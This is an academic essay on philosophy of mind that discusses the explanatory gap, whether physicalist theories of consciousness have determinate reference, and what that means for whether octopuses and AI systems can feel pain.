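Block assumes that Data either is or is not conscious, whether or not we can find out. Papineau has argued that there may be no fact of the matter. Birch reconstructs his reasoning by asking how the concept of consciousness could come to refer to a physical property. An a posteriori physicalist can't say that it does so by describing a causal role. Nor can people's beliefs about consciousness settle what the concept refers to, since on this view many of them are false, for instance that consciousness is irreducible. We don't defer to experts about what the word means, as we do with "arthritis", because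 textbook definitions rely on our own experience. The remaining option is that we apply the concept to certain states of our own, and it refers to whatever those states have in common.

Those states probably have at least two properties in common. One is a functional property, such as carrying information that is available throughout the brain. The other is the neural property that realises it in us. Papineau argues that nothing in the concept, or in how we use it, favours one over the other.

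Peter Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Someone might call certain areas near her home "that sort of neighbourhood". Those areas are all fairly prosperous and have few guns. To find out what the phrase applies to in another country, where prosperous areas may be full of guns, we can take her there and ask. But we can't put a person into an octopus's mental state and ask whether it is "that sort of state", and Carruthers thinks there is no fact about what she would say.

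Nicholas Shea suggests looking at the inferences people make successfully with the concept. If our speaker predicts that someone will soon clear up the litter in "that sort of neighbourhood", and prosperity explains why she is usually right, then she is talking about prosperity. We make such inferences about consciousness too, for example that if I consciously see something now, I will probably remember it later. But Birch doubts that this helps, because the functional property explains the connection with memory at one level and the neural property explains it equally well at another. Inferences about insects or robots might distinguish the two properties, but we would already have to know which of those inferences were correct.

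McLaughlin, by contrast, holds that each type of experience is a specific neurobiological state, even if nobody has discovered which one. According to Closer To Truth, critics complain that this may be impossible to test. If Papineau is right that "pain", unlike "water", does not definitely refer to one property, then neither the neural identity nor the functional one is definitely true, and it is unclear what an observer could discover. Papineau's view does not support dualism, because a physicalist can accept either candidate, but it is considerably weaker than the claim that pain *is* a particular physical state.

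Papineau would say that we expect a definite answer because we still half believe in dualism. If consciousness were an extra ingredient, each creature would either have it or not. Biologists kept the distinction between living and non-living things after they stopped believing in vital forces, because living things share clear features such as reproducing and sustaining themselves. He doubts that conscious states share anything comparable, beyond being available for reasoning and the control of action. He compares them to the events on the television news, which are there because they attracted the cameras and not because they have any special radiance. Many people will find it easier to accept that there is no definite answer about faint sensations than about whether an animal is in agony.

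### Animals and machines

Birch describes an experiment by Crook (2021) on Bock's pygmy octopus. Octopuses injected with acetic acid groomed the injured spot, and stopped when they received a local anaesthetic. They also came to avoid the chamber where they had received the acid and to prefer the one where they had received the anaesthetic. Animal welfare researchers widely regard such behaviour as evidence of pain. If pain is a functional property, they may well be right. But if pain is a property of the neocortex, which only mammals have, octopuses are not in pain, however they behave. If there is no fact about which of these properties pain is, further experiments on octopuses will not settle whether they feel pain.

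Birch thinks this matters a great deal for ethics. Any category that evolved gradually has borderline cases, and we can hope that few living species are among them. Indeterminacy between a neural and a functional property would be much more widespread, and could affect birds, fish, insects, crabs and octopuses. Birch holds that if an animal's interests register in its conscious experience, they deserve higher priority than the interests of a similar but unconscious animal. For all these animals, there might then be no fact about whether their interests deserve that priority. *Ethics without sentience* reports that François Kammerer argues that such an indeterminate property cannot be a satisfactory basis for moral status.

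The same choice arises for machines. If pain is a neural property, a silicon duplicate that functions exactly as we do is never in pain. It might still have some other experience with a different physical basis, but McLaughlin rules that out too, because he thinks every type of experience is neurobiological. If pain is instead a functional property, the duplicate is in pain whenever its states play the right role.

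Current writing about AI divides along similar lines. Block has long held that there is more to consciousness than functional organisation. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth questions whether computation is enough and explores biological alternatives. But in a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, cited in *AI and Consciousness*, 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent expected it by 2100.

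Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, measure how much a judgement about consciousness depends on the choice of property. They distinguish five levels for describing a system, which are its outward behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its organisation as a living body and its relations with its surroundings. They treat the claim that consciousness needs a particular material as a further restriction on what can realise these levels. They combine evidence about a system with a person's confidence that each level is the one that matters. For current language models, the resulting probability of a capacity for consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They present these figures to show how sensitive the answer is to those assumptions, not as estimates.

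Their method requires a discoverable connection between physical organisation and experience, and they set aside theories that deny it. *AI and Consciousness* likewise assumes that disagreements about conscious machines are about more than how to apply a word. On Papineau's view, that assumption may be false for a machine that shares our functional organisation but not our neurons. Engineers could then know everything about how the machine works, and there would be no further fact to discover about whether it was in pain.

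## The explanatory gap and the limits of the defence

Suppose neuroscientists established that pain is a particular brain state. Many people would still want to know why that state hurts. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, called this missing explanation the *explanatory gap*. He thought that Kripke's argument had revealed the gap, but that Kripke had drawn too strong a conclusion from it.

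### From what is possible to what is intelligible

Levine agrees with Kripke that the identities of heat with molecular motion and of pain with C-fibre stimulation are necessary if true. He also agrees that both seem as if they might have been false, and that Kripke's way of explaining this impression away works only for heat. But he thinks a physicalist can "just stand pat" and say that pain and C-fibre stimulation could not occur separately, however easily we imagine it. Whether they could depends on what pain is, not on what our knowledge lets us imagine.

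In *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, Levine suggests that Kripke went wrong by following Descartes in expecting a really clear idea to show how things could be. Levine sees no guarantee that the world matches our ideas in this way. Even if Kripke is right that whatever seems to be a pain is a pain, he still needs the premise that someone could seem to be in pain without C-fibre stimulation, and he can't establish it by pointing out that this seems possible.

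So he turns an argument about what is possible into one about what we can understand. Physicalism could still be true, but he concludes that if pain is C-fibre stimulation, the identity leaves something important unexplained, and that we therefore can't determine exactly which identity of this kind is true.

Functionalists face the same problem, in his view. Suppose that being in pain is being in some functional state F. Block imagined the nation of China organised so that it is, as a whole, in F. It seems possible that the nation would feel nothing, so we can ask why being in F should hurt.

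### Heat and pain compared

Levine compares what physicists explain about heat with what physiologists explain about pain.

| | Heat | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| The identity | Heat is the motion of molecules | Pain is C-fibre stimulation |
| What people knew it did | It expands mercury, makes some gases rise and makes people feel warm | It follows injury and makes people avoid what injured them |
| How science explains this | Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules have these effects | A sharp object excites nerve endings, these excite C-fibres, and the C-fibres set off avoidance |
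| What else belongs to the ordinary concept | Nothing | How it feels |
| How science explains that | There is nothing left to explain | Nobody can say |

Levine thinks that before people knew about molecules, they thought of heat as something with certain effects. Once physicists show how molecular motion produces those effects, they have explained everything about heat that needed explaining. Physiologists can explain a good deal about pain in the same way, such as why someone who steps on a nail pulls her foot back. But nothing about C-fibre stimulation seems to explain why it feels like pain rather than like something else.

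Levine agrees that physics doesn't explain why warm things feel as they do. But the feeling of warmth is an experience, so explaining it is part of the same problem of explaining consciousness rather than a gap in the explanation of heat.

Levine finds the point easier to see with colour. Let R be the full physical story of what happens when someone sees a red McIntosh apple, and G the story for a green cucumber. The stories differ in the wavelengths that reach the eye and in the receptors and processors that respond to them. But we can just as easily imagine G going with the experience that actually goes with R, and neither story explains why it doesn't.

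In his later essay, Levine adds that the appearance of contingency runs in only one direction for water. We can conceive of something other than H2O filling the lakes and boiling in kettles. But if we hold the rest of chemistry fixed, he thinks we can't conceive of H2O failing to do these things. With pain and C-fibre stimulation, we can conceive of either without the other. Levine's account explains why Kripke's explanation fails for pain. If nothing about C-fibre stimulation makes it intelligible that it should hurt, we will naturally be able to imagine it without pain. In his 1983 paper, Levine finds the same idea in John Locke, who thought that God had attached our sensations to the motions of tiny particles and could have attached them differently.

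Not every fact needs an explanation. Levine mentions the gravitational constant, whose value, he was told, doesn't follow from any more basic law. He accepts this as a brute fact, so perhaps we should also accept it as a brute fact that C-fibre stimulation hurts. Levine admits that he can't fully answer this suggestion without a theory of what makes something intelligible. But he finds it odd that a brute fact should occur only in highly organised systems such as brains, when physicalists expect the facts about such systems to be intelligible from the facts about their parts. Smart makes a very similar complaint about the dualist's basic laws, so a physicalist who treats the link between a brain state and its feel as brute loses some of the advantage that Smart claimed.

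### Whether anyone could deduce that water boils

Levine works through one explanation in detail, of why water boils at 100 °C at sea level:

1. The molecules in liquid H2O attract one another and move at different speeds.
2. Some of the fast ones near the surface escape this attraction and enter the air.
3. The escaping molecules exert a pressure, which rises with the average energy of the molecules in the liquid.
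4. At 100 °C this pressure equals the pressure of the atmosphere.
5. Large bubbles then form in the liquid and burst at its surface, so the water boils.

Levine thinks that, given a full enough version of this story, we can't conceive of H2O not boiling at that temperature. With pain, we can add as much detail about neurons as we like and still coherently imagine that nobody feels anything. He treats conceivability as a test of explanation. If we have explained why something happens, we shouldn't be able to conceive of the explaining facts without it. Otherwise we would still wonder what makes the actual case different from the one we conceive.

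The fifth step moves from talk of molecules to the everyday words "water" and "boils". Levine thinks our concept of water allows this because it is the concept of whatever plays a certain causal role. We identify water with H2O because H2O is responsible for water's freezing, boiling and being liquid at room temperature. Finding plenty of H2O in lakes would not have been enough. If H2O were in everything, as protons are, we wouldn't call it water.

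He admits he has no theory of concepts to support this. If everything people believe about what water does is part of their concept of water, every discovery about water changes the concept. If only some of those beliefs are essential, nobody has identified which, because whichever beliefs are proposed, it seems possible to have the concept without them.

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, argue that people can apply a concept without being able to define it. They use an example from Edmund Gettier. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but anyone who has the concept of knowledge can see that it isn't knowledge, even though philosophers have tried for decades to define knowledge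 and failed. In the same way, someone with the concept of water could recognise water from a sufficiently detailed description that never used the word.

Chalmers and Jackson add to the physical truth *P* all the truths about experience, a statement that the world contains nothing further, and information about who the thinker is and what time it is. They imagine a machine that stores the physical facts, gives its user any of the experiences, and lets her inspect any region of the world. A user with no other information about the world could find out which liquids were water and whether they were boiling.

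Chalmers and Jackson need the truths about experience because we recognise many ordinary things partly by how they look and feel. If truths about pain don't follow from physics, then many truths about water probably don't follow from physics alone either, so the contrast between water and pain is less simple than it first appears. Chalmers and Jackson say that scientists set the experiential side of such things aside and explain the rest. They disagree about whether the truths about experience follow from *P*, and they leave the question open in this paper.

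Block and Stalnaker (1999) deny in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* that even water meets this standard. In a passage that Chalmers and Jackson quote, they imagine a woman who has never heard of molecules. She receives a complete theory of physics and a description of boiling water in the theory's terms. She can't deduce that the description is of boiling, because for all she knows the liquid in her own lakes and kettles is XYZ. Chalmers and Jackson reply that she lacks only the information that the theory describes her own surroundings, which they had already allowed for.

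Block and Stalnaker also imagine a non-physical "ghost heat" that exists alongside molecular motion and does everything it does. There would then be two kinds of heat, so physics alone can't imply that heat is molecular motion. Chalmers and Jackson reply that adding the statement that nothing else exists rules out ghost heat. Block and Stalnaker object that this statement is not part of physics. That is true, but a physicalist about pain has to accept such a statement too, so it seems fair to include it.

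A third objection is more difficult. When we decide, without investigating, what would count as water in some strange situation, we may be relying on a preference for simple theories and on other habits of thought that we absorbed from science. If so, our knowledge of the answer isn't a priori, even though we made no new observations to reach it. Chalmers and Jackson reply that a reasoner could tell from a complete description of a world whether it was simple, so she wouldn't have to assume that it was. She could also apply her concepts to a world that wasn't simple. This shows that she needs no prior belief about how simple the world is. It is less clear that it shows where she gets her rules for applying a word when the evidence conflicts. Chalmers and Jackson say that having the concept supplies these rules, and that where it doesn't, people refine the concept by a decision.

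Polger, in *H2O, ‘Water’, and Transparent Reduction*, sides with Block and Stalnaker. He puts the supposed deduction in its simplest form:

1. H2O is the watery stuff around here.
2. If H2O is the watery stuff around here, then water is H2O.
3. So water is H2O.

Observation supplies the first step, and the concept of water is supposed to supply the second. Polger points out that nobody has ever completely reduced water to physics, by this route or any other. Even if we could explain water this way, it wouldn't follow that we have to explain everything physical this way. Chalmers and Jackson would have to rule out other kinds of explanation without assuming that theirs is the right one.

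If Block and Stalnaker are right, physicalists need not worry that nobody can deduce pain from physics, since the same is true of water. But this wouldn't close Levine's gap. People who have learned the chemistry don't wonder why water boils when its molecules behave like that, but people who have learned the physiology still wonder why C-fibre stimulation hurts. If neither explanation is a deduction, something other than deducibility must account for the difference.

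### Mass in relativity

McQueen (2015), in *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment*, uses a case from physics to test both the demand for deduction and the intuition that no physics could meet it for consciousness. It can seem obvious that a thing's mass is the sum of the masses of its parts. In Newtonian mechanics this is true, and textbooks derive it from the laws for single particles. Take three particles that act only on one another. Every force between them has an equal and opposite partner, so the forces add up to zero, and since force is mass times acceleration:

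m₁a₁ + m₂a₂ + m₃a₃ = 0

If particles 2 and 3 are bound rigidly together, they have the same acceleration, and m₁a₁ = −(m₂ + m₃)a₂. The bound pair therefore responds to a force just as a single particle of mass m₂ + m₃ would.

The textbook derivation covers only objects whose parts all accelerate together. McQueen extends it to other objects, with some philosophical assumptions about how the word "mass" applies. He thinks physicists count the textbook version as a good explanation because it suggests that a general deduction exists. If there were no such deduction, he says, we should arguably deny that Newton's laws explain why masses add up. This argument supports Levine as well as Chalmers and Jackson.

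In special relativity, masses don't add up. The mass of a composite object depends on the total energy E and total momentum p of its parts:

m = √[(E/c²)² − (p/c)²]

A photon has no mass. But if two photons of equal energy travel in opposite directions, their momenta cancel while their energies add, so the formula gives the pair a mass greater than zero.

McQueen uses this to construct a parody of the argument about consciousness. Someone who thought it a priori that masses add up could have argued:

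1. It is conceivable that *P* is true and nothing has a mass that differs from the sum of its parts' masses.
2. So nobody could deduce from *P* that anything has such a mass.
3. So if anything has such a mass, physics does not explain it.

But if *P* includes special relativity, physics does explain it. The first step seemed right only because the arguer didn't know what *P* contained. In special relativity, "mass" could refer to either of two quantities. One is additive, meaning that its value for a whole is the sum of its values for the parts, but it depends on the observer's frame of reference. Modern physicists use "mass" for the other, which is the same in every frame but not additive. McQueen suggests that a complete physics might similarly give us reason to apply "consciousness" to a physical property, however wrong this seems now.

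He says that Chalmers and Jackson mistakenly treat it as a priori that masses add up. This is a little unfair, because they raise it as a question and say that one could include the relevant principles in *P*. But the example shows that a claim can look a priori and turn out to be false.

It is less clear that anything similar could happen with pain. Relativity replaced one account of how objects respond to forces with another, and Chalmers thinks no account of that kind implies how anything feels. McQueen replies that before relativity, nobody could have seen how the intuition about mass might be overturned either. He claims only that the argument about consciousness is inconclusive, which seems right.

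The example helps a priori physicalists more than it helps the physicalists who compare pain with water. If a future physics removed the intuition, as relativity did for mass, people could deduce from that physics that we are conscious. A posteriori physicalists say nobody will ever be able to do this.

### Asking why Hesperus is Phosphorus

A posteriori physicalists often reply to Levine that identities don't need explaining. Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, says this is because an identity could not have been otherwise. It makes sense to ask why Mark Twain had two names, or why nobody told you that he was Samuel Clemens, but not why he was Samuel Clemens. Likewise, if pain is C-fibre stimulation, there is no reason why it is.

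Papineau also asks what we could explain by deducing an identity that we couldn't explain by accepting it on ordinary evidence. Suppose we discover that pain is C-fibre stimulation, and that bodily damage causes C-fibre stimulation, which makes people avoid the source of the damage. We can then explain why damage causes pain and why pain makes people avoid the source of the damage, even if none of this is part of our concept of pain. Kim would disagree, because he thinks that identities only let us rewrite explanations. We also don't need to deduce an identity to be justified in believing it. We learned by observation that water expands when it freezes, and the fact that H2O does the same is good evidence that water is H2O.

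Chalmers and Jackson reply that this confuses what there is with what we know. An identity may need no further fact to make it true, but we can usually deduce it from other facts. A person might know that someone whose parents called him Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn* under the name "Mark Twain", and that we use both names because of him. She could then deduce that Twain was Clemens. Chalmers and Jackson imagine a sceptic who accepts these facts but insists that Clemens only used the name and that Twain never existed. The sceptic isn't missing any fact and has at most made an odd decision about how to use a name.

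On the a posteriori physicalist's view, nobody could deduce the identity of pain with a brain state from more basic facts, so the physicalist has to add it to physics to derive anything about pain. A dualist adds a law connecting brain states with pains and uses it to derive the same things. The physicalist's explanations therefore have the same structure as the dualist's, even though she thinks pain and the brain state are one thing and the dualist thinks they are two. Chalmers and Jackson go further and argue that any regularity in nature that nobody could deduce from something more basic is a fundamental law, which would make the physicalist a dualist.

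A physicalist can resist this last step, because a law relates two things, and whether there are one or two things doesn't depend on what anyone can deduce. But the comparison still shows how little the identity explains. If you ask why this brain state goes with this feeling and not another, a dualist says that it is a basic law, and a physicalist says that they are the same state. Physicalism may well be the better theory, for the reasons of economy that Smart gave, but it doesn't make it any clearer why the state feels like that.

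Levine pointed out that even after we identify pain with a physical state, we can still ask why that state feels the way it does. Physics and chemistry can explain why the motion of molecules does what heat does. But however much science we learn, it still seems a substantial question why the state that does what pain does should feel like pain. Anyone who says that identities need no explanation should be able to say why the identity of pain with a physical state still seems to need one.

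### Papineau's diagnosis

Papineau accepts that identifying pain with a brain process seems to leave something unexplained, and he thinks this is because we don't fully believe the identity. If the brain produced pain as something extra, it would be reasonable to ask why some brain processes produce it and others don't, and why they produce this particular feeling. According to Papineau, people who ask these questions are still thinking of pain as something extra, even if they call themselves physicalists. On his account, the feeling of a gap comes from resisting the identity, so it isn't evidence that the identity leaves anything unexplained.

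Part of his evidence is the way people talk. Many who insist they are not dualists say that the brain "generates" consciousness or "gives rise to" it. This language suggests two different things, as when fire gives rise to smoke. Nobody says that H2O gives rise to water, because they are the same thing.

Papineau also argues that someone who knows Cicero was Tully should, if anything, find it easier to suppose Cicero without Tully than to suppose a zombie. She could take "Cicero" to mean the greatest Roman orator and "Tully" the greatest Roman statesman, who might have been different people, but she can't reinterpret "pain" in a similar way. Yet of the two, only the zombie seems possible at first glance, even to committed physicalists. Papineau infers that they don't fully believe that pain is a physical state.

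This doesn't quite follow. Papineau himself says that physicalists may have to live with the intuition indefinitely, much as he knows that the earth is moving but feels as if the ground is not. He describes this as having contradictory beliefs at two levels. One could equally say that he believes only that the earth is moving, though it doesn't feel that way to him. If so, a physicalist could fully believe the identity and still find that zombies seem possible.

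His diagnosis may still be right about much of the puzzlement. A person who thinks of pain as something separate that the brain gives off will want to know how the brain produces it, and no answer will satisfy her, because the brain produces no such separate thing.

### Where the intuition might come from

Papineau says that all of us have an intuition that mind and brain are distinct, and he thinks dualism seems compelling even to people who have never come across the arguments of Kripke and Jackson. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness*, which compared consciousness with digestion, gives him only limited support, because people's answers about consciousness were mixed. Answers to a questionnaire may also reflect what people were taught as much as how things strike them.

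Papineau considers several possible causes. Western culture took dualism for granted for centuries, partly because of Christianity, and Richard Rorty thought that people raised as materialists would find nothing puzzling about mind and brain. Stephen Yablo has suggested that the intuition about zombies might fade. Papineau doubts it, because he suspects the cause lies in how our minds are built.

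The psychologist Paul Bloom argues that infants develop into dualists without being taught, because we have one mental system for thinking about people's minds and another for thinking about physical objects. Anything we encounter engages one system or the other, so mind and matter seem to be separate realms. This explains why stories about people swapping bodies are so easy to follow. Papineau objects that the account predicts too much, because the system for thinking about minds also deals with beliefs. If I think you believe that Jack stole the tarts, I don't feel that your belief must be non-physical. He thinks the intuition concerns only states that feel like something. Unlike the comparison with digestion, an experiment that asked the same people about beliefs and about pains would test this directly.

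Papineau has long preferred his own explanation of the gap, that thinking about an experience by having or imagining it makes the scientific description seem to leave the experience out. Pär Sundström tests this with the statement that the experience of seeing red is John's most salient current experience. We may well imagine red when we think of "the experience of seeing red", but we need not when we think of "John's most salient current experience". If Papineau is right, we should therefore feel that the statement can't be true, but we don't. Papineau replies that we may secretly imagine red for John's experience too, and that further experiments would be useful.

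Andrew Melnyk suggests that when we accept an identity, we normally merge two mental files into one. If the files for a feeling and for a brain state are in different parts of the brain, we may be unable to merge them, so the identity keeps seeming wrong. Papineau worries that this would also make us resist the claim that redness is a certain way of reflecting light, and Melnyk answers that we do resist it.

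Physicalists therefore have several possible explanations of the intuition and little evidence for choosing between them. One of these explanations, or a similar one, must be right if the intuition alone is to explain why there seems to be a gap.

### What the identity leaves unexplained

Suppose one of these explanations is right, and someone has lost the intuition altogether. She believes that pain is C-fibre stimulation as calmly as she believes that water is H2O. She can explain the causes and effects of pain, but she still can't explain two things.

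She can't explain why this state has its particular character. She may know that R is the experience of seeing a tomato and G that of seeing a cucumber. She might even explain why red looks more like orange than like green, if the brain states for red and orange are more alike. But she could not have worked out which was which from her knowledge of R and G without first matching them with people's experiences.

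She also can't explain why the state has any character at all. Much of what happens in her nervous system doesn't feel like anything. She can list the states that do feel like something and describe how they differ physically from the rest, but she can't explain why those differences make one state a feeling and another not.

Papineau would say that in both cases she is only asking why something is itself. If she accepts that the difference between R and G *is* the difference between the two experiences, no further fact is missing. This reply is consistent, and nothing in Levine's argument refutes it. But she is still in a worse position than a chemist. With enough computing power, a chemist could work out from a new liquid's structure roughly when it would boil, before anyone had heated it, but the physicalist could not work out what it was like to be in an unfamiliar brain state even from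 a complete description of it.

Loar and Balog would say that she can't make the prediction because of her phenomenal concepts. If Chalmers's dilemma fails, their explanation succeeds, but it still doesn't enable her to make the prediction.

Levine argues that the same lack of explanation prevents us from deciding which physical property pain is. If some feature of C-fibre stimulation explained why it hurts, we could look for that feature in a creature with a hydraulic nervous system, where valves open instead of fibres firing. If the creature had the feature, it would feel pain as we do. As things are, we can't rule out that pain is the property of having either firing fibres or opening valves, the sort of either-or property that Block later considered for Commander Data. Levine called this "a very undesirable consequence of materialism". In 1983 he thought that a materialist could escape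 it only by denying or dissolving the intuition that there is more to explain. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine’s Explanatory Gap*, he has since come to doubt that physicalism can provide the explanation, and has moved towards strong emergentism, on which experience arises from physical organisation as something genuinely new.
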